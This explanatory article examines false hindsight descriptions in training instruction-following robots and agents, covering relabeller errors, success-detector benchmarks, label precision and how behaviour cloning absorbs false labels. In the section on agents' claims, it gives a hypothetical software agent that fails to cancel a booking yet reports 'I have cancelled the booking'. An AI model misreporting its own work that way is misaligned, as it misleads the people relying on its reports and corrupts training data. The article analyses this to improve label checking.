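# False hindsight descriptions in training agents to follow instructions

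## What a hindsight description is and what makes it false

Hindsight relabelling uses failed attempts to train robots and software agents to follow instructions. When an agent does something other than what it was told, a person or a model reviews the record and writes a description of what the agent did. The attempt then goes into the training data with this description in place of the original instruction, and the agent is trained as if it had been given the description as its instruction.

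An episode is one attempt by the agent, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in it. A hindsight description is a sentence written afterwards about the episode, and the relabeller is the person or model that writes it. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes the current observation and an instruction and gives the next action.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a robot policy built on a model that handles both images and text.) In one episode, the robot was told to "put the green container in the bowl" but put the tape in the bowl instead. The episode scores zero under the original instruction but is a success under "put the tape in the bowl", and it includes steps the robot will need later, such as closing on an object, carrying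 it and finding the bowl. On a physical robot arm, adding relabelled failures raised success on the target task from 0% to 56% within 160 training attempts, while the same learning algorithm without them reached 22%.

All of this depends on the sentence being true. If the relabeller had written "put the green container in the bowl", the training data would pair that instruction with actions that move some tape. A hindsight description is false when it describes an action or outcome that the trajectory does not contain.

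### From goal positions to sentences

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method without language, for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It addressed tasks where the only reward is a yes-or-no signal for finishing. A beginner almost never finishes, so nearly every episode gets the same score and there is nothing to learn from. The paper gives the example of a hockey player who misses the net on the right. The same shot would have gone in if the net had stood further to the right, so one can replay the episode with the net moved instead of drawing only the usual conclusion that the shot was bad.

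In the smallest experiment by Andrychowicz and colleagues, the environment is a row of *n* bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to reach a randomly chosen target pattern. With 50 bits there are about 10<sup>15</sup> patterns, so an agent that gets a signal only at the target will in practice never get one. A standard algorithm (a deep Q-network) solved the task only up to 13 bits. When they also replayed each episode as though its final pattern had been the target, the same algorithm solved it up to 50 bits.

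The commanded goal influences which actions the agent picks but not what those actions do to the world, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) makes explicit. A trajectory is therefore sound evidence about any goal it happened to reach, so it is legitimate to change its goal after the fact.

In the 2017 robot experiments, the goal was a point in space where a box or a puck should end up. The relabeller copied the object's final position from the simulator, so it could not be wrong about where the object ended up.

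A sentence describing an outcome can't be obtained as directly as a position. In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in a video-game environment, where an agent told to "Go to the armor" reaches a blue torch and a teacher supplies "Go to blue torch". The teacher was a program with access to the game's internal state, so its sentences were true for the same reason the box positions were, but nobody has that access outside a simulator. In *HIGhER*, Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) pointed out that there is no obvious way to map camera images to instructions in words, and that language allows goals no single position encodes, such as "fetch a ball that is not blue". They trained a network to write the instructions, using the agent's own successes as examples because the reward in those episodes confirms that the instruction matches the outcome. After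 five million steps, the network's accuracy was 78%.

Some outcomes aren't worth describing. Any position can serve as a goal position, but a person wouldn't ask a robot to hover its arm over an empty patch of table. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) therefore relabels only where the robot has interacted with an object.

Later relabellers have mostly been general-purpose models. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to write instructions for unsuccessful episodes. Xu and colleagues use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video along with text and produces text. Their model receives the video and a list of the objects in the scene, and it can abstain by answering that the robot accomplished nothing. These models can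 describe far more than a hand-written program can, but they lack the program's guarantee that the description is true.

### Learning from descriptions alone

In the work so far, the agent usually has a reward as well, and the description only redirects it. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) removed the reward. Its agent gets a request, carries out a sequence of actions, and then receives only a teacher's description of the completed activity, with no score, demonstration or hint that it did badly. The agent then adjusts its policy to make its recorded actions more probable given the description. This is a form of behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions given the observation and the instruction.

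Training on hindsight descriptions works, even though the agent only imitates itself, because the descriptions share words with the requests. Suppose the request is "turn right, walk to the kitchen" and the teacher describes the result as "turn right, walk to the bedroom". The agent went to the wrong room, but the episode is still a correct example of turning right and walking to a room. The agent will learn "kitchen" from another episode.

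Nguyen and colleagues tested this on navigating photographed houses and on editing words with regular expressions (short programs that match and replace text). The teachers were models fitted to human-written data. In the houses, the agent that learned from descriptions succeeded on 31.9% of test requests, compared with 32.0% for an agent that learned from demonstrations of the correct actions and 20.5% for the better of two reinforcement-learning agents. On word editing, the corresponding figures were 89.0%, 93.0% and zero. Learning from descriptions took roughly five to nine times as many episodes as learning from demonstrations to reach a comparable level.

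Without a reward, the data cannot show when the teacher is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues therefore require the teacher to be consistent, meaning that how likely it is to describe an execution with a given sentence should be close to how likely that sentence is to be a request the execution fulfils. Their convergence proof assumes a perfectly consistent teacher, so it does not cover one that sometimes reports things that did not happen.

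*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) develops a general theory of the same protocol. It models the teacher as a probability distribution over instructions, because one response can be described in many ways. The agent's hidden score is the probability that the teacher would have described its response with the original instruction. This makes theorems easier to prove, but it also makes the teacher the standard of success. If a teacher regularly wrote "stack the block" when the agent had only touched it, touching the block would score well as a response to that instruction. Showing that the teacher is mistaken requires a test that doesn't depend on the teacher's descriptions.

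### The formal condition

Andrychowicz and colleagues supplied one in 2017. Every goal *g* comes with a test, written $f_g(s)$, which equals 1 if the state *s* satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. The relabeller is a function *m* that takes a state and returns a goal. The condition on it is

$$f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

When the relabeller *m* produces a goal from a state, that state must pass the goal's test. For box positions, the test is whether the box lies within a small tolerance of the goal. The state always passes because *m* returns the box's own position as the goal.

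*Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) restates the condition for sentences, with a VLM in place of *m*. The VLM receives only an image of the state, but its sentence still has to be true of the state itself. If the image looks the same whether one block is resting on another or just behind it, the VLM has to return the same sentence (or draw from the same set of sentences) in both cases, so only a sentence true of both scenes is certain to be correct.

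For many instructions, a single state is not enough to test whether the agent succeeded. The final image doesn't show, for example, whether the agent followed "Push the block away and bring it back." Cideron and colleagues note that the test can run on the whole trajectory τ instead. This version fits the definition of a false description, in which the relabeller returns a sentence *d* and the trajectory fails the test for *d*, so $f_d(\tau) = 0$.

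A description can be true of the end state but false of the trajectory, as in one of the word-editing examples from Nguyen and colleagues. The agent writes a regular expression that replaces every *n* with *c*, which turns "embolden" into "emboldec". The teacher sees only the two words, and "replace the last letter with c" correctly describes the change. But it is false as an instruction for the agent's program, which turns "now" into "cow", not "noc". Nguyen and colleagues address this by showing the teacher several word pairs at once.

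The opposite error is to credit the agent with something that was already true. If the red block is beside the blue one when the episode begins and stays there, "put the red block beside the blue block" passes a test on the final state even though the robot didn't put it there. The relabelling procedure in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids this by keeping only instructions that were unsatisfied before a step and satisfied after it.

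*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives a similar definition for software agents. A new goal is valid for a trajectory if the agent's observations support every factual claim the goal implies, and if two separate language models are each sufficiently confident that the trajectory carries it out. The first requirement is strict, like the one-or-zero test, because a sentence with two true clauses and one false clause fails. The second requirement differs because it measures whether two models agree, and both can be wrong about the same episode.

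### One scene, several descriptions

A description can be poor without being false. For example, a robot arm is told to "stack the red block on the blue block" on a table that holds a red block, a blue block and a green cup. The gripper comes down beside the red block, touches it, pushes it a centimetre along the table without lifting it, and backs away. In this example, the later tests will cover three tasks: touching the red block, touching the blue block, and stacking the red block on the blue one.

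| Hindsight description | True of the episode? | Names a tested task? |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the red block | Yes | Yes |
| Touch something on the table | Yes | No |
| Slide the red block along the table | Yes | No |
| Stack the red block on the blue block | No | Yes |
| Touch the blue block | No | Yes |
| Pick up the green cup | No | No |

"Touch the red block" leaves out the push, but it still meets the formal condition, which requires a goal that the episode satisfied, not a full account of the episode. Every usable description omits something. Several descriptions can also be true of the same episode. In an example from Sumers and colleagues, "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow" fit the same state.

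"Touch something on the table" is vague, but it is true because the agent did touch something on the table. It does little to teach the agent which object is which, since it would be just as true of an episode in which the agent touched the cup.

An irrelevant description is one that names none of the tasks in the test. "Slide the red block along the table" is specific and true but still irrelevant, though it would be correct if the test included sliding. An accurate label can also count as irrelevant because of its wording. Sumers and colleagues counted labels by looking for the ten object names used in their instructions, so a VLM that called the racket a "ping pong paddle" produced an irrelevant label.

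Of the two false descriptions that name a tested task, one has the right object but describes an event that never happened, and the other gets the kind of event right but names the wrong object. The formal test scores both as 0. "Pick up the green cup" is also false, but it isn't a tested task and is counted below with the irrelevant descriptions.

### Accuracy and precision

Sumers and colleagues measure a set of labels by label accuracy and label precision. Label accuracy is the number of correct descriptions divided by the number of trajectories described. Label precision is the number of correct descriptions divided by the number of descriptions that name a task of interest. Irrelevant descriptions therefore lower accuracy but don't affect precision.

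Two hypothetical relabellers each describe the same 100 episodes. Relabeller A always names one of the tested tasks and is right 80 times. Relabeller B is right 60 times, writes something irrelevant 35 times, and names the wrong task 5 times.

| | Correct | Irrelevant | False | Label accuracy | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeller A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
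| Relabeller B | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60/100 = 60% | 60/65 ≈ 92% |

A has higher accuracy but lower precision than B. Of the labels that name a tested task, one in five is false in A's data, compared with one in thirteen in B's.

Precision and accuracy can both make a relabeller look better than it is. A relabeller that wrote one correct description and 99 irrelevant ones would have a precision of 100% but would teach the agent almost nothing. Accuracy can be inflated by abstention. If B had declined to label its 35 irrelevant episodes and the trainer had dropped them, only 65 described trajectories would remain, and B's accuracy would rise from 60% to 92% without any additional correct labels. An accuracy figure for a relabeller that can abstain therefore means little without the number of discarded episodes.

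Choosing between A and B means deciding whether 20 more correct labels are worth 15 more false ones. That depends on how much a false label harms a policy compared with an irrelevant one. Neither ratio measures this, but Sumers and colleagues later examined it by retraining agents on label sets with different mixtures of false and irrelevant labels.

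## How relabellers come to describe events that did not happen

False descriptions are often plausible. Many name something that usually happens in such a scene or that the robot was about to do, so a person skimming a dataset can easily miss them. Some arise because the prompt implies that the robot accomplished something, and others because the recording doesn't show what the relabeller needs to see.

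### Prompts with no room for "nothing happened"

A model asked for a description will usually produce one. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, an agent plays Craftax, a Minecraft-style survival game. A language model then reads a text log of each episode and lists the instructions the agent completed. The answer template has slots for short and long instructions, which the model could leave empty, but nothing in the prompt suggests doing so. The prompt also forbids instructions about moving or exploring, so if the agent only walks across grass, the model has no permitted way to describe the episode.

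The worked example in the prompt contains a false label. In the example, the agent chops a tree, places a crafting table, makes a wooden pickaxe, sleeps and wakes up. But one of the "completed" instructions in the sample answer ends with making a stone pickaxe, the next step in the game, which the agent never took. Worked examples can also lead a model to guess, as Flamingo, the VLM that Sumers and colleagues used, tended to do when its prompt included a few of them.

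Models often fail to say that an event did not happen, even when the prompt gives them that option. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video models report human movements that a clip does not contain. One of its multiple-choice tests uses pairs of nearly identical clips, only one of which contains the target action. The options are the target action, two random actions and "None of these". Ten open models scored between 51% and 64%. If both kinds of clip are equally common, a model that always picked the target action would score 50%.

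### Lists of permitted answers

Some relabellers choose a sentence from a list instead of writing one. *Policy Adaptation from Foundation Model Feedback* (Ge, Macaluso and colleagues, 2022) used this method to adapt a robot policy to new tasks and surroundings. The policy first attempts randomly generated instructions and gets many of them wrong. A relabeller then picks the instruction that best matches each recording, and the policy trains on the relabelled recordings by behaviour cloning.

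The relabeller is a modified version of CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors so that matching pairs have similar vectors. Given the recorded images *o* and a list *L* of instructions, it returns

$$\hat{l} = \arg\max_{l \in L} \; f_v(o)^\top f_t(l),$$

where $f_v(o)$ is the vector for the images and $f_t(l)$ is the vector for the instruction *l*. In one episode the instruction was to put the letter T in the cyan bowl, but the arm put the letter A in the blue bowl. The list contained an instruction for exactly that outcome, and the relabeller found it.

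The formula returns the highest-scoring instruction even when every candidate is false. For example, if the arm drops the letter A on the table between two bowls, every "put … in …" instruction is false. The formula still returns one of them, probably one that names the letter A and a nearby bowl, which gives a specific but false description of a task that matters.

Ge and colleagues report that their relabeller retrieved the right instruction 99.3% of the time in an unfamiliar simulated environment. They measured this on demonstrations that each completed one of the listed instructions, so the right answer was always available. The policy's own play may complete none of them. In that environment, the policy completed the first instruction of a test sequence only 69% of the time before adaptation. For the tabletop tasks, the researchers also discarded recordings whose best match scored below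 a threshold. This removes episodes that resemble nothing on the list, but a near miss can look enough like a success to score above the threshold.

The method still raised success at placing shapes in coloured bowls from 17.8% to 35.0% in simulation and from 24% to 82% on a physical arm. The relabelled data was therefore useful overall, but these gains don't measure how many labels were false.

### What a single frame leaves out

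CLIP was originally trained on single images paired with captions of static content. The last frame of a recording doesn't show whether the robot moved a sliding door or the door was already in that position. Ge and colleagues therefore gave the model the first and last images for pick-and-place tasks, and eight frames from each recording for tasks with continuous motion. They also added layers that combine information across frames.

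Across four designs of those layers, the adapted policy completed between 1.46 and 1.73 consecutive instructions on average, compared with 1.38 before adaptation. The designs differ only in how the relabeller handles time, so better labels probably explain why some designs did better, though this comparison doesn't measure label accuracy directly.

More images don't help if the relabeller fails to reconcile them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) studies success detectors, which are models that receive an instruction and a recording and answer whether the robot succeeded. A relabeller has to make the same judgement about any event it describes, so the error of mistaking a failure for success would also lead it to write a false description. In one episode, a robot was supposed to put food in a box, but its gripper never closed. From one camera, some grapes appeared to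 be between the jaws, while two other cameras showed them on the table. The detector received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded.

### Approach mistaken for completion

Navasardyan and colleagues also found that a model counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In another episode, a toy ended up at the mouth of a drawer. The model's written reasoning included the question of whether the toy was inside or just at the opening, but concluded that the robot had succeeded without answering it.

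The researchers found these cases by reading a small share of the errors without a fixed protocol, and they make no statistical claim from them, but their detector scores are consistent with the cases. On assembly tasks that depend on contact between small parts, the best of 13 detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.60, and the average was 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector recognises, so guessing scores 0.50. Xu and colleagues include a separate contact check in their relabelling system.

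Chen and colleagues measured a similar error in video of people. They cut clips before the final event and asked models whether that event was in the video. For diving, they varied the cut and asked one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, about the diver's entry into the water:

| Point at which the clip ends | Clips where the model wrongly reported the entry |
|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 19% |
| 20% | 55% |
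| 30% | 86% |
| 40% | 97% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

None of these clips shows the diver reaching the water. The researchers also asked the reverse question, whether the video shows *no one* doing the action. For clips that ended halfway, the correct answer was "yes", but the model gave it only 12% of the time, so a habit of answering "yes" can't explain the result.

Open-ended description is closer to what a relabeller does. When Chen and colleagues asked ten models to describe the actions in clips with the ending removed, the models included the missing ending in 5.7% to 66.8% of their descriptions, and eight of the ten did so more than 40% of the time. These figures probably overstate the risk for robot recordings. The clips showed sports and other activities chosen for their predictable endings, and all ten models were fairly small (7 to 8 billion parameters). A clip that stops early also contains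 nothing to contradict the expected ending, whereas a robot recording usually continues after the failure.

Contrary evidence doesn't always prevent the error. In a kitchen episode from Navasardyan and colleagues, the gripper drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. The model's reasoning still describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

### Expectations about objects and about success

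Models also rely on what usually happens to an object. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of errors in video models, gives the example of a model claiming that a watermelon breaks after someone shoots it, though the video shows it intact. Chen and colleagues measured this effect by asking models about actions that did not occur in a clip. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 57% of the time when the action was rare for an object in the clip, and 23% when it was among the most common.

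Among common pairings, the model was right 67% of the time about actions closely tied to a particular object, but only 30% of the time about generic actions that people perform on almost anything, such as picking up and putting down. This matters for robotics because many instructions for robot arms consist mostly of these generic actions.

A shortage of recorded failures may also contribute. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, note that large robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. They made artificial failures by cutting videos short and by pairing successful videos with instructions the robot had not carried out, the reverse of hindsight relabelling. A model trained to rate progress from 1 to 5 had an average error of 0.85 points when its training data included these failures and 1.45 when it didn't. Average error counts overly generous and overly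 harsh ratings alike, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer false reports of success.

### The original instruction as a hint

If the prompt includes what the robot was supposed to do, the relabeller may describe the plan instead of what the recording shows. In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues used a VLM to split long demonstrations into shorter, labelled pieces. The VLM first writes a list of sub-tasks from only the instruction and the opening frame. It then receives the full video, with a prompt stating that the robot is performing the task, and matches the sub-tasks to times in the video.

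In a worked example in the second prompt, the instruction is to put a white mug on the left plate, but the sub-tasks move it to the right plate. The sample answer repeats the move to the right plate, yet describes the sequence as a way of putting the mug on the left plate. At least one of these labels must be wrong.

Kuramshin and colleagues worked with demonstrations, so the statement that the robot is performing the task was normally true, but in hindsight relabelling it would often be false. Removing the hint has a drawback, though, because the researchers got poor results when they asked the VLM to divide a video without a list of sub-tasks.

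Leading questions are a known problem, and some benchmarks use them deliberately. *CounterVid* (2026) describes EventHallusion, a test that pairs videos of ordinary events with questions worded to suggest something that did not happen. The instruction given to a success detector can also act as a leading question. After a failed attempt to stack objects, one model in *FailBench* assumed success unless there was evidence of failure, concluded that there was no reason to believe the robot had failed, and reported success.

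### An agent's actions and claims taken as results

A relabeller that reads text depends on what the log records, which in Craftax is an observation and the chosen action at each step. If the agent chooses "make stone pickaxe" without any stone, the log still lists the action, and only the inventory in the next observation shows that it had no effect. The worked example in the prompt lists actions without observations, so it doesn't show the model how to make this check.

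Software agents add another source of error because they write about their own work. Suppose an agent has to cancel a hotel booking, clicks a button that does nothing, and finishes with "I have cancelled the booking." A relabeller that relies on this message will write "cancel the hotel booking". Ding's proposed rule that the agent's observations must support every factual claim would exclude this label, but only if the relabeller treats the closing message as a claim and checks it against the website.

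### How often success detectors accept failures

Navasardyan and colleagues provide the broadest measurements. They collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and tested 13 detectors. About three quarters of the failures had occurred naturally rather than by design. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. One source consisted entirely of failures, 30 scripted kitchen episodes, so every "success" answer there is a false one:

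| Detector | Failures accepted, out of 30 | Average balanced accuracy on the other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 0.69 |
| Guardian | 21 | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | 30 | 0.62 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0 | 0.51 |

Thirty episodes are too few for a precise rate, and Gemini accepted 18 in the first run and 13 in the second. RoboFAC-7B's perfect score is misleading because it answers "failure" to almost everything. On another source, it rejected 28 of 30 real successes.

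RoboReward-8B accepted every kitchen failure, even though it ranked first of 22 models on Lee and colleagues' own human-verified test of 2,831 episodes. All five detectors trained specifically to recognise robot failures scored below the general-purpose models they started from, two of them by a negligible margin. *Guardian* (2025) reports that its detector recognised 91% of successful executions and 76% of failed ones on its own test sets, so it accepted about 24% of failures. In many of the failures it accepted, the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong position.

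The strongest recent result comes from *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), an independent researcher's evaluation of his own detector. The detector reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes from a robot model included in its training. On robots and laboratories that were not in its training, it ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time. The model it was built from scored 90% with the same inputs, so the additional training did not improve performance on unfamiliar robots.

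The reference labels in these tests come from people and simulators and also contain errors. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their benchmark by hand and replaced any sample whose label was wrong or ambiguous.

### Why rare events get the least reliable labels

A detector's error rates do not by themselves determine how many of its positive labels are true. That also depends on how often the event happens. Suppose a relabeller detects 90% of real door openings and wrongly reports an opening in 10% of the episodes without one. For 1,000 episodes, the results are:

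| Episodes with an opening | True "opened the door" labels | False "opened the door" labels | Share of these labels that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The relabeller is equally good in every row, and 90% of its yes-or-no judgements are correct each time. The last column falls because there are fewer openings to detect and more episodes in which it can wrongly report one. If *p* is the share of episodes that contain the event, *r* the share of real events the relabeller detects, and *q* the share of other episodes in which it reports the event anyway, then

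$$\text{label precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + q(1-p)}.$$

This is label precision with a single task of interest. If only 5% of 1,000 episodes contain an opening, the relabeller can make at most 5 false reports in the other 950 to reach 90% precision, a rate of about 0.5% instead of 10%.

An event rate of 5% is realistic for a weak policy. Before reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues' starting policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of trials and opened a drawer in 10%. With the error rates from *Guardian*, about 17% of success labels would be true at a 5% success rate, compared with 79% at 50%. Labels therefore tend to be least reliable for the tasks a policy is worst at, where it most needs good training data.

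Common benchmark scores can hide this. One source in *FailBench* originally contained 31 successes among 524 attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 in balanced accuracy on a sample from it. If the model were equally good at recognising successes and failures, applying it to all 524 attempts would give about 28 true success labels and 54 false ones, so its precision would be 34%. But the same score is consistent with any precision from about 22%, if every error is a failure labelled as a success, to 100%, if every error is a success labelled as a failure. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) measures false-success recall, the share of truly failed episodes that a detector flags, because overall accuracy is misleading when one outcome dominates.

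Hindsight relabelling can increase the imbalance. If a trainer relabels only episodes that a reliable test has marked as failures, the agent carried out the original instruction in none of them, so any label that repeats that instruction is false, however accurate the relabeller is elsewhere.

The table holds *q* constant as the policy changes, but *q* is unlikely to stay the same. A better arm that reaches the handle and slips gives the relabeller much more reason to report an opening than one early in training that never gets near the door. In the diving test, false reports rose from 19% to nearly 100% as the clips came closer to the final event. Suppose training raises the share of real openings from 5% to 20%, but the new failures are near misses and false reports rise from 10% to 50%. Label precision would then be 31%, about the same as before the policy improved.

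## What a policy learns when it imitates a falsely described episode

Behaviour cloning makes the recorded actions more probable under whatever instruction the relabeller attached to them, even if the agent did not carry out that instruction. If the agent never opens the door in some of the episodes labelled "open the door", the policy learns a mix of opening the door and whatever the agent did instead.

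### The best fit is a mixture

Take all the recorded decisions at one state *s* under one instruction *g*, and let $n(a)$ be the number that chose action *a*. Behaviour cloning looks for the probabilities $\pi(a|s,g)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a n(a)\,\log \pi(a|s,g).$$

The maximum lies at the observed frequencies, for the same reason that 40 heads in 50 tosses make 0.8 the best estimate for a coin. Some of these decisions come from episodes in which the event that *g* describes really occurred, and the rest come from episodes in which it didn't. Separating them gives

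$$\pi(a|s,g) = q(s,g)\,\pi_{\text{true}}(a|s,g) + \bigl(1-q(s,g)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{other}}(a|s,g).$$

- $\pi(a|s,g)$ is the probability that the trained policy chooses action *a* in state *s* when told *g*.
- $q(s,g)$ is the share of the data at state *s* with label *g* in which the event really occurred.
- $\pi_{\text{true}}$ describes how the agent acted at *s* in those episodes.
- $\pi_{\text{other}}$ describes how it acted at *s* in the falsely labelled ones.

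The share *q* resembles label precision, but it applies to one state and one instruction. Suppose a fraction *p* of the episodes labelled *g* are true, and that true and false episodes contain on average $v_{\text{true}}(s)$ and $v_{\text{false}}(s)$ decisions at state *s*. Then

$$q(s,g) = \frac{p\,v_{\text{true}}(s)}{p\,v_{\text{true}}(s) + (1-p)\,v_{\text{false}}(s)}.$$

The same label precision can therefore produce a high *q* in one state and a low *q* in another.

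Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, derive a similar mixture for data that combine expert and non-expert demonstrations. Their result is for density matching, which imitates by comparing how often the policy and the demonstrators take each action in each state. The fitted policy equals the expert's only if every demonstration came from the expert. Their remedy assumes that experts supplied more than half of the data, which they call a typical assumption for noisy data. Hindsight labels for rare events can easily violate this assumption.

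In their setting the actions themselves are poor, whereas relabelled data may pair the wrong instruction with actions that would be good for another one.

### Stopping at the door handle

Suppose 50 episodes are labeled "open the door". In 40 of them, the robot pulls the handle and the door opens. In the other 10, it reaches the handle and stops. The robot behaves the same way in all 50 episodes until it reaches the handle, so even the 10 falsely labeled ones are correct examples of approaching the door.

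If we treat the handle as a single decision between pulling and stopping, then *q* is 0.8, $\pi_{\text{true}}$ always pulls and $\pi_{\text{other}}$ always stops. The trained policy therefore gives pulling a probability of 80%. It will stop at the handle 20% of the time if it samples its actions, but it will always pull if it takes the most likely action.

| Episodes that open the door | Episodes that stop at the handle | How often a sampling policy opens it | Likeliest action |
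|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 80% | Pull |
| 30 | 20 | 60% | Pull |
| 26 | 24 | 52% | Pull |
| 24 | 26 | 48% | Stop |
| 15 | 35 | 30% | Stop |

Each additional false label lowers the sampling policy's success rate by two percentage points. The policy that takes the most likely action is unaffected until false labels become the majority, and then it never opens the door. Collecting ten times as many episodes with the same proportion of false labels would not change either policy's success rate.

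The relabeller in the earlier example, which detected 90% of openings and falsely reported an opening in 10% of the episodes without one, would cross this threshold for a rare event. If the door opened in 5% of episodes, only 32% of its "opened the door" labels would be true. If all the false labels came from episodes that stopped at the handle, the policy would be about twice as likely to stop there as to open the door.

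Robot actions are often continuous, which creates another way to fail. Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022) point out in *ABC* that behaviour cloning trains a policy towards the average action when the policy is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with one peak. Suppose four fifths of the episodes labelled as opening the door succeed by turning the handle 60 degrees, and the rest stop without turning it. The average is 48 degrees. If the latch needs 50, a policy that outputs this average will never open the door, even though most of its labels were true.

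Treating the handle as one decision also ignores how long the robot spends there. A robot may choose an action several times a second. Suppose it pulls on its first step at the handle in each successful episode, but waits there for 20 steps in each stopped episode, until the recording ends. The data then contain 40 pulls and 200 waits, so *q* at the handle is 17%, although label precision is still 80%. A policy that takes the most likely action will wait forever. A policy that samples its action based only on the current image will pull with probability one sixth at each step, so it has a 97% chance of pulling within 20 steps.

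The result changes again if the policy can also see how long it has been waiting. Only the stopped episodes contain a second step at the handle, so a policy that has waited once will keep waiting. If the policy samples its actions, it opens the door 80% of the time, as in the single-decision version. Trimming idle time from recordings can therefore matter as much as correcting some of the labels.

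### Scattered and systematic errors

If a policy always takes the likeliest action, false labels do more damage when the mislabelled episodes all show the same behaviour. Suppose 50 episodes are labelled "open the door", but the agent pulls the door open in only 20. If it stops at the handle in the other 30, stopping is the likeliest action. But if those 30 are split equally among six behaviours, such as pushing the wrong way, letting go or turning back, each has only 5 examples and pulling is still the likeliest. A policy that samples its actions pulls 40% of the time in both cases.

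Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove the corresponding result for classifiers. Let there be *K* possible answers, and let a fraction α of the training labels be wrong. If the errors spread evenly over the other *K* − 1 answers, the right answer remains the most common while

$$1-\alpha > \frac{\alpha}{K-1}, \qquad \text{that is, while} \qquad \alpha < \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

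With ten answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the classifier can tolerate any error rate below 90%. If errors always turn a given answer into the same wrong answer, the limit falls to 50%. Priebe and colleagues trained image classifiers under both kinds of error, and accuracy held up well until the error rate came close to the limit for that kind.

In their experiments, the wrong label is the output the model must predict, whereas in hindsight relabelling it is the instruction, which is an input. The calculation still applies because the policy also receives a mixture of right and wrong outputs for the same input, with 1 − *q* in place of α. But the proof assumes unlimited data, and the 90% figure requires errors to be spread evenly.

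False descriptions are unlikely to be spread evenly across episodes. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the term non-uniform noise for errors whose rate depends on the individual example, and a relabeller produces this kind if it describes near misses as completed tasks. Near misses also teach a wrong action at the point where success depends on the right one. If a robot stops at the door handle and the relabeller writes "open the door", the episode teaches the policy to stop there. If the robot wanders into the kitchen instead, the same description teaches a wrong turn earlier on, but nothing about what to do at the handle.

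A systematic labelling error can teach a policy a consistent but wrong meaning for an instruction. If most episodes labelled "open the door" show a robot stopping at the handle, the policy will learn to walk to the handle and stop. It may do this very reliably, and more data from the same relabeller would make it even more reliable.

### What omitted and irrelevant descriptions cost

If the relabeller describes a real door opening as "walk across the room", or abstains, the episode is left out of the data for "open the door". With 40 true openings and no false labels, losing 10 leaves 30 examples, all of which still show the agent pulling the door open. The policy has less to learn from and may lack examples from some starting positions or with some kinds of handle, but none of the remaining examples trains it to stop without opening the door.

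Omissions can still lower *q* if they remove true labels and leave false ones. In the earlier example of 40 openings and 10 stops, if the relabeller gives 20 of the openings irrelevant descriptions, 20 pulls and 10 stops remain, and the probability of pulling falls from 80% to 67%. Omission is harmless to the meaning of *g* only when the remaining labels are true, or when the relabeller omits true and false labels at the same rate.

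The loss of data can matter in practice. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, gave wrong instructions to 30% of the demonstrations in two real-robot datasets. On one of them, which covered simple tabletop actions, they compared three ways of handling the errors that their detector found:

| Treatment of flagged demonstrations | Success across all actions | Success at placing objects |
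|---|---|---|
| Kept with the wrong instruction | 73.8% | 50% |
| Discarded | 78.8% | 40% |
| Kept with a corrected instruction | 90.0% | 65% |

The overall figures come from 80 trials each but the placing figures from only 20, so the drop in placing from 50% to 40% is a difference of two trials. The pattern still fits the mixture, since discarding a falsely labelled episode removes its wrong evidence about *g* but also a usable example of how to move the arm.

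### When instructions influence one another

The mixture formula treats every instruction separately, as though the policy kept a different table of actions for each sentence. Neural networks instead share what they learn across sentences. An agent can learn from descriptions only because of this sharing, but it can also cause a true description of one behaviour to interfere with another instruction.

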